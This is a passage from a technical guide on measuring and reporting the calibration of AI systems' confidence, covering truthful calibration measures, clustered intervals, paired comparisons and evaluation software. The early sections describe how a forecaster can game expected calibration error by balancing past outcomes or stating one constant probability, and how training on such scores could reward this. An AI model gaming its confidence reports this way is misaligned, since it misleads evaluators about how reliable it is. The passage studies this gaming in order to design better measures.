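Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give a simple example. Events come in groups of three: a fair coin flip, an event that never happens, and an event that always happens. The forecaster knows this and sees each outcome before the next forecast. A truthful forecaster states 0.5, 0 and 1. A strategic one uses the certain events to balance the coin:

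| Forecaster | Coin flip | Never happens | Always happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic, after heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Strategic, after tails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In every group, the strategic forecaster states 0.5 twice, and exactly one of those two events happens. Its calibration error is therefore exactly zero. The truthful forecaster's coin flips rarely split evenly, so it gets a positive error. For 100 groups:

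| | Truthful | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ECE | 0.013 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The strategic forecaster looks better calibrated, but it has thrown away information and doubled its Brier score.

A forecaster can also lower its measured error without seeing the outcomes, by giving every case the same probability. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises its binned ECE, whatever the outcomes. Positive and negative residuals cancel only within a bin, so they cancel most when all cases share one bin. For a calibrated system with 200 rows and ten bins, always stating the overall success rate would cut the expected binned ECE from about 0.07 to at most 0.03.

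### Truthful calibration measures

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them. Even a measure that is always zero is truthful, so Haghtalab and colleagues also require completeness and soundness. Roughly, completeness means that the average error of calibrated forecasts approaches zero as the record grows, and soundness means that the average error of miscalibrated forecasts does not.

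The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because correct forecasts of fair coin flips score 0.25 no matter how many flips there are. ECE and several smoother alternatives are complete and sound, but they are not truthful, because the strategic forecaster in the example gets zero error on all of them.

Haghtalab and colleagues' measure selects each forecast with probability one half, computes a smooth calibration error on the selected forecasts, and averages that error over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster can no longer count on one outcome to cancel another, because the selection may include only one of them. In the example, both forecasters get exactly the same expected error under this measure. In general, the expected error of truthful forecasts is within a constant factor of the lowest that any strategy can achieve.

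Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, add a requirement that the measure limit the losses of anyone who acts on the forecasts. They prove that no complete measure that meets this requirement can be even approximately truthful in every case. The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. Their measure for that setting also selects forecasts at random. It then adds up the residuals of the selected forecasts at or below each threshold and takes the largest total, ignoring sign, much like the running total of residuals that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues use.

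Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster states all its probabilities before seeing any outcomes and the outcomes are independent. Hartline and colleagues divide the rows at a random boundary between 0 and 1, square the total residual on each side, add the two squares, and divide by N². Their measure is the average of this over all boundaries. Its expected value has two parts:

squared error of the stated probabilities + Σ π(1 − π) / N²

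Here π is each row's true probability. The second part is noise that the forecaster can't change. The usual squared binned error divides each bin's total by the bin's size, so the noise grows with the number of occupied bins, which favors forecasters that use fewer bins.

The proof assumes that outcomes are independent, so that their variances add. If several rows are answers to the same question, the noise is larger when they fall on the same side of the boundary, so a forecaster could gain by spreading its probabilities for that question across the boundary.

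The debiased pair estimator also removes most of the reward for using fewer bins, because a calibrated system's estimated error averages zero with any number of bins. But a forecaster that sees outcomes as it goes can still game the estimator. The strategic forecaster in the example would get a slightly negative estimated error, while a truthful one would average zero.

When an error measure uses only the confidence in a chosen answer, a system can also sometimes lower its error by choosing an answer that is probably wrong. If the chosen answer has a true probability q of being right, its noise is q(1 − q), which is 0.24 at q = 0.6 but only 0.09 at q = 0.1. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by N, to the error. The noise term for each row becomes 1 − q², which is lowest for the most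 likely answer. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, changing the number of bins could reverse rankings based on the usual confidence error, but rankings based on the truthful measures were much more stable.

In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no complete and sound calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees outcomes along the way, even if the outcomes are independent.

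For example, suppose n fair coin flips come before n events that are certain to happen. Very rarely, every coin lands tails. A truthful forecaster then looks badly miscalibrated, because it gave heads a probability of 0.5 n times and heads never came up. If it keeps stating 0.5 for the certain events, exactly half of its forecasts come true and it looks perfectly calibrated. A complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the rows must give the second record a better score, so truthful forecasting is not the best strategy. The full proof extends this result to measures that depend on order.

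The guaranteed gain from this strategy is tiny, because the required run of tails is very unlikely. Gokul and colleagues also show how to get very close to exact truthfulness. They take an existing measure, subtract an allowance for noise, set negative results to zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The most a forecaster can gain by misreporting, relative to the truthful forecaster's error, then shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows.

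### Training and selecting systems on a calibration score

These theorems describe an ideal forecaster that knows the true probabilities, and none of these papers shows a language model balancing its record on purpose. One inference for AI systems is that a developer who picks the version with the lowest binned ECE will tend, even unintentionally, to favour versions that state nearly the same probability every time. The stated confidence that Alves and Vermeersch tested fits this pattern because it clustered near the overall accuracy.

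A system needs feedback to balance its past errors, and most models don't get any during an evaluation. A system that remembers outcomes could balance its errors, and training that rewards low calibration error over a whole sequence could in principle teach it to.

A proper score such as the Brier score is a safer training target. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained language models with a reward that combined answer correctness with a Brier score for stated confidence. This substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

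Training with a proper score doesn't guarantee good calibration, however. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model trained with a Brier reward got stuck at a confidence of about 0.1 while its accuracy kept improving. The paper attributes this to the model probably treating a 0 to 100 scale as 0 to 10, so this was a training failure rather than gaming of the measure.

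Selecting the system that scores best also makes it look better calibrated than it is, even with a truthful measure. Suppose ten versions all have a true mean residual of −0.05, and a developer tests each on its own 200 independent questions. The best-looking version will typically have a measured mean residual only about 0.01 from zero. The developer should therefore retest the chosen version on questions that were not used to choose it.

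## Reporting the result

An evaluator who reports a calibration figure such as "ECE = 0.07" also has to state which replies they dropped, how many versions the developer tried, and whether the error bar treats ten answers to one question as ten independent trials. Any of these can change the conclusion, and readers can't work them out from the figure alone.

### What a reader needs

A report should first give the system's exact version, the dates of the test, the sampling temperature, the reasoning setting, and any tools or memory. In *DecisionPivot*, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 40 "decision models", which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of options. They list the exact revision of the open models and the two days on which they called a hosted one, so a later evaluator can tell whether a different result comes from a different system. Repeat runs are also worth reporting.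 When Zhuang and colleagues ran one of their own models a second time, its overall score barely moved but 5.6% of its answers changed. If the developer chose the version from several candidates, the report should give the number of candidates.

The reader also needs to know exactly how the evaluator obtained the probability. On a multiple-choice question, "token probability" can mean the probability of the chosen letter, or that probability divided by the total for all the answer letters, so the report should specify which. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* computed ECE both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two values differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case they were 0.891 and 0.066. For stated probabilities, the reader needs the full prompt. The paper recommends repeating the test with a second wording that asks for the number on a different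 scale.

The rule for marking answers right or wrong matters just as much. In the same study, five models averaged 80% on a set of science questions, but only 14% when the prompt told them to reason first. The scoring program read only the first character of each reply, which was usually the start of a word such as "The" or "Let" when the models reasoned first. A program that searched the same replies for the final answer measured 76% accuracy. If the models had stated high probabilities, the first program's scores would have made them look very overconfident. Evaluators should keep the full replies so that others can score them again.

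The evaluator should next report the population the claim is about and the numbers of rows, questions and independent clusters. These three counts can differ enormously, and the number of independent clusters usually limits the precision. The evaluator should also give the estimator's formula and the number and type of bins, and say whether these were fixed in advance. It helps to add the value that a perfectly calibrated system would get by chance on the same record.

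An unsigned calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the report should include the signed mean residual. Zhuang and colleagues give an error of 24.0 percentage points for the model Clef flash and 6.6 for their own AutoThink. Clef flash was clearly overconfident when it stated a probability of at least 90%, since only 58% of those answers were right. AutoThink was right on about 90% of the answers for which it stated a probability *below* 90%, which suggests underconfidence. Readers can work this out from the paper's other figures, but a signed residual would have shown it directly.

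An interval is hard to interpret without its resampling unit, because the same data can give a narrow interval when rows are resampled and a wide one when documents are. The reliability diagram should show the number of clusters in each bin as well as the number of rows, since a point based on 400 rows can be much less certain if those rows came from only eight documents.

Finally, the report should give the share of unusable replies for each prompt and dataset, and explain how the evaluator handled them. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in just 0.2% of its replies to one prompt on a sentiment test. Averaging this result with those for other prompts would hide the near-total failure behind a moderate-looking rate of 60% to 70%. The way an evaluator handles failures can also create miscalibration. Zhuang and colleagues count a failed reply as wrong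 and give every option the same probability, so a failure on a yes-or-no question adds a residual of −0.5. If 5% of such replies failed, an otherwise calibrated system would have a mean residual of about −0.025.

### A model report

For the bin in the invented evaluation, a report could look like this. The details of the system are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.1, unchanged throughout; temperature 1.0; no search, no memory between questions; only version tested |
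| Probability | Number written beside each answer, with one fixed prompt (printed in full) |
| Outcome | Right or wrong according to a checked answer key |
| Claim | Single replies to new questions about new documents of the same kind |
| Whole record | 2,000 rows, 200 questions, 40 documents |
| This bin | 400 rows, 40 questions, 8 documents; bin boundaries fixed in advance |
| Unusable replies | None |
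| Mean stated probability | 0.85 |
| Share right | 0.78 |
| Mean residual | −0.07 |
| 95% interval | −0.24 to +0.10, with documents as the unit and a multiplier from the t distribution |
| Debiased squared calibration error | 0.000, from pairs of rows in different documents |

A full report would repeat the lower half of the table for every bin and add the reliability diagram.

The evaluator could have printed any of three intervals around −0.07, depending on the unit treated as independent:

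| Unit | Interval | Claim it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Row | ±0.04 | 400 answers to 400 unrelated questions, which this record does not contain |
| Question | ±0.10 | New questions, if those about the same document had nothing in common |
| Document | ±0.17 | New questions about new documents |

The claim is about new documents, so ±0.17 is the right choice. The report can also include the other two if it labels them clearly, because they show how much the grouping matters.

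The squared error in the report supports the same conclusion. The squares of the eight document totals happen to sum to 784, which is also the square of the bin's total residual, so the estimate from pairs in different documents is exactly zero. The observed gap is no larger than ordinary differences between documents would produce, on average, for a calibrated system.

The conclusion could then read:

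> On these 40 questions, the system stated 85% and was right 78% of the time, so it was overconfident on them. The questions came from only eight documents. On new documents of the same kind, the system's mean residual could plausibly be from −0.24 to +0.10, so this test does not show whether it would be overconfident on those.

"The system is significantly overconfident" would be the wrong conclusion because it relies on the interval for rows. "We found no significant miscalibration, so the system is well calibrated" would also be wrong, because it treats a lack of evidence for miscalibration as evidence of good calibration. The interval that includes zero also includes a gap of 24 percentage points, and an equivalence test would not show that the system is calibrated to within any tolerance below about 20 percentage points.

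The report can also state how much data would settle the question. If other documents vary as much as these eight, the evaluator would need a little over 60 documents, each with five questions in this bin, to narrow the interval to ±0.05.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose a second system answers the same 40 questions ten times each, always states 0.80, and is right 316 times. For simplicity, let these 40 questions be the whole test. (In a real comparison, the evaluator shouldn't use a bin defined by one system's probabilities, because the other system may have stated quite different probabilities for those questions.) The mean residuals for each document are:

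| Document | First system | Second system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.15 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| B | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| C | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| D | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| E | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| F | −0.11 | −0.02 | +0.09 |
| G | −0.35 | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| H | −0.37 | −0.32 | +0.05 |
| Mean | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.06 |

The interval for the difference is +0.06 ± 0.03, even though the separate intervals, −0.07 ± 0.17 and −0.01 ± 0.15, overlap almost completely. It is narrower because both systems do poorly on documents G and H, and that shared difficulty cancels in the last column. Ignoring the pairing would give about ±0.20.

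Miller gives a formula for the gain from pairing. If the two systems' standard errors are SE₁ and SE₂, and their scores have correlation r, then

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

For clustered data, r must be the correlation between the cluster averages. Here it is 0.99, which is unusually high. At r = 0.5, with equal standard errors, pairing halves the variance. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula gives one half. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation for each pair of models.

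A precise estimate of the difference in residuals doesn't show which system is better calibrated. The second system's residual is higher by 0.03 to 0.09, which is an improvement only if the first system's true residual on new documents is far enough below zero. If that residual were +0.05, well inside its interval, the second system's would be about +0.11, which is worse.

To check whether the second system is better calibrated, the evaluator can repeatedly redraw the eight documents with replacement, using the same redrawn set for both systems, and compare how far each system's mean residual is from zero. The second system is further from zero in about a quarter of the redraws, so these data don't show that it is better calibrated, although they do show that it is less confident relative to its accuracy. The same procedure works for other measures, such as AUROC or the Brier score.

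A comparison of two confidence methods for one model should use the same answers as well as the same questions. Alves and Vermeersch couldn't keep the answers the same, because asking the model to state a score in its reply changed what it answered. On six datasets not used for training, the model answered 60.4% of questions correctly when it also stated a score and 65.4% when it didn't. This change in answers could account for part of any difference in calibration between the methods.

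When an evaluator compares many systems, some differences will look significant by chance. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so tests at the 5% level would give 1.8 false alarms on average if all nine were identical. Holm's method keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas applied it to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the models' results question by question, which would probably have separated more of the models.

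A small number of clusters limits how many comparisons an evaluator can make. In the invented example, the differences for all eight documents are positive, so a sign-flipping test gives its smallest possible p-value, 2/256 = 0.008. That is convincing for one comparison, but with 36 pairs the first threshold is 0.0014, which no result from eight documents can meet. The evaluator would need at least 11 documents before any pair could pass.

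### Current practice

Three papers from October and November 2026 show how much reporting still varies:

| Source | Bins | Interval for calibration error | Resampling unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 15 of equal width | None | None |
| Alves and Vermeersch | 10 of equal width | For each method | Single answers |
| *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* | 10 with about equal counts | For differences between methods | Whole tasks |

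Zhuang and colleagues give an interval for every metric in their table except calibration error, and state that they did not quantify its uncertainty. The calibration errors of the seven models in the table run from 5.8 to 24.0 percentage points on 7,800 generated questions, a range far too wide to be chance. But their own two models differ by only 0.8 points (5.8 and 6.6). Sampling error alone would be roughly half a point even if the questions were independent, so a reader can't tell which of the two is better calibrated.

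For their other metrics they resample groups of related questions, which is a sound choice. Most of their questions come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail. In one pair, the price plus shipping must be below 500.84 kronor, and the totals are 500.83 and 500.85. A model called Perplexity Decider gave "yes" a probability of 0.86 for the first and 0.84 for the second, so its residuals were +0.14 and −0.84. A model that overlooks the decisive detail will be right on exactly one question in each pair, which makes the correlation within pairs negative and the design effect less than 1. Resampling single questions would then make the interval too wide, rather than too narrow as is usual with related questions.

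Even so, that unit is appropriate only for a claim about more questions from the same 13 task generators. Perplexity Decider answered every question correctly in 70.1% of groups of two or more questions, with a published interval of 68.7% to 71.5%. Its rate on individual task types ranged from 33.8% to 97.5%. If the 13 types are a sample of the decisions a product might face, the interval widens to about 70% ± 15 points. Zhuang and colleagues don't report calibration error by task type, but it could vary similarly.

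Alves and Vermeersch compute their intervals by resampling individual answers 2,000 times. The intervals are narrow, at 0.07 to 0.08 for the ECE of stated confidence and 0.21 to 0.22 for that of the trained classifier. But about 98% of the answers are to questions from SQuAD, a reading test with several questions on each passage, and Miller lists SQuAD among the tests that need clustered standard errors. With five questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2 between answers on the same passage, the intervals should be about a third wider. That would not affect the contrast between 0.07 and 0.22, but it could affect closer comparisons, such as the AUROC difference of 0.03 (interval 0.01 to 0.04) between two of the other methods.

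*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* has the strongest design of the three. Its method breaks the claim that an AI agent has completed a task into smaller claims, has a model state a probability for each, and multiplies them. The evaluation redraws whole tasks, which keeps the runs of different agents on the same task together. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the new method has an ECE of 0.09 and a rival based on token probabilities has 0.10, but the interval for the paired difference includes zero, so the result does not establish that the new method is better calibrated.

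The new method's main advantage over the rival on those tasks is better discrimination. The rival's scores cluster near the overall success rate, and its AUROC is 0.47, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.57 for the new method. Asking a model for its confidence gives an even higher AUROC (0.66) but an ECE of 0.18. A table of calibration errors alone would not show these differences in discrimination.

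The paper does not correct for making 18 comparisons of ECE. If none of the differences were real, about one interval would exclude zero by chance. The 16 that do are therefore strong evidence overall, though any single borderline result is less certain. The main results table also reports ECE without intervals, and the absolute size of these values is hard to interpret. On the smallest benchmark, with 219 runs, the new method's ECE is 0.11, but a perfectly calibrated method would average about 0.08 with ten bins and independent rows, so much of the 0.11 could be noise. This upward bias inflates low errors more than high ones, so it probably makes the new method's advantage look smaller than it is.

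### Software

Standard tools handle much of the arithmetic, but the user still has to choose which unit to treat as independent. Miller noted in 2024 that the evaluation framework Inspect had a built-in standard error based on the central limit theorem, and that OpenAI's Evals framework used a bootstrap. Either method gives intervals that are too narrow if the user treats clustered rows as independent.

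The evalci library by Chandrahas covers more of the steps. It takes a table with one row per item, model and score, and can read the output of two widely used evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. It offers a cluster bootstrap, paired tests, sample-size calculations, and Holm's correction across all pairs of models. Chandrahas checked the routines against independent implementations or exact enumeration.

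The user still has to make the statistical decisions. The library's standard intervals for right-or-wrong scores assume independence, so applying one to the 400 rows of the invented bin would give about ±0.04. The paper describes no estimator of calibration error, no reliability diagram and no paired test that takes clusters into account. An evaluator can work around most of this:

1. Compute the residual for each row and use it as the score.
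2. Average the residuals within each independent cluster, here the eight documents.
3. For one system, run the paired test on these averages against a column of zeros. For two systems, run it on their averages for the same documents.
4. If there are many pairs, apply Holm's correction to the p-values.

With 12 or fewer clusters, the library's permutation test tries every pattern of signs, so its p-values for the eight documents are exact. They are 0.38 for the first system alone and 0.008 for the difference between the two systems. With more clusters, the test samples patterns at random, and the number of draws limits how small a p-value can be. With 10,000 draws the minimum is 0.0001, which Holm's method multiplies by 36 to give 0.0036, the value Chandrahas reports for all five significant gaps between neighbours.

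The interval needs more care than the p-value. With eight documents, a bootstrap interval is about a quarter narrower than one based on the t distribution, so the evaluator should calculate the t interval separately, which requires only the mean and standard deviation of the eight document averages.
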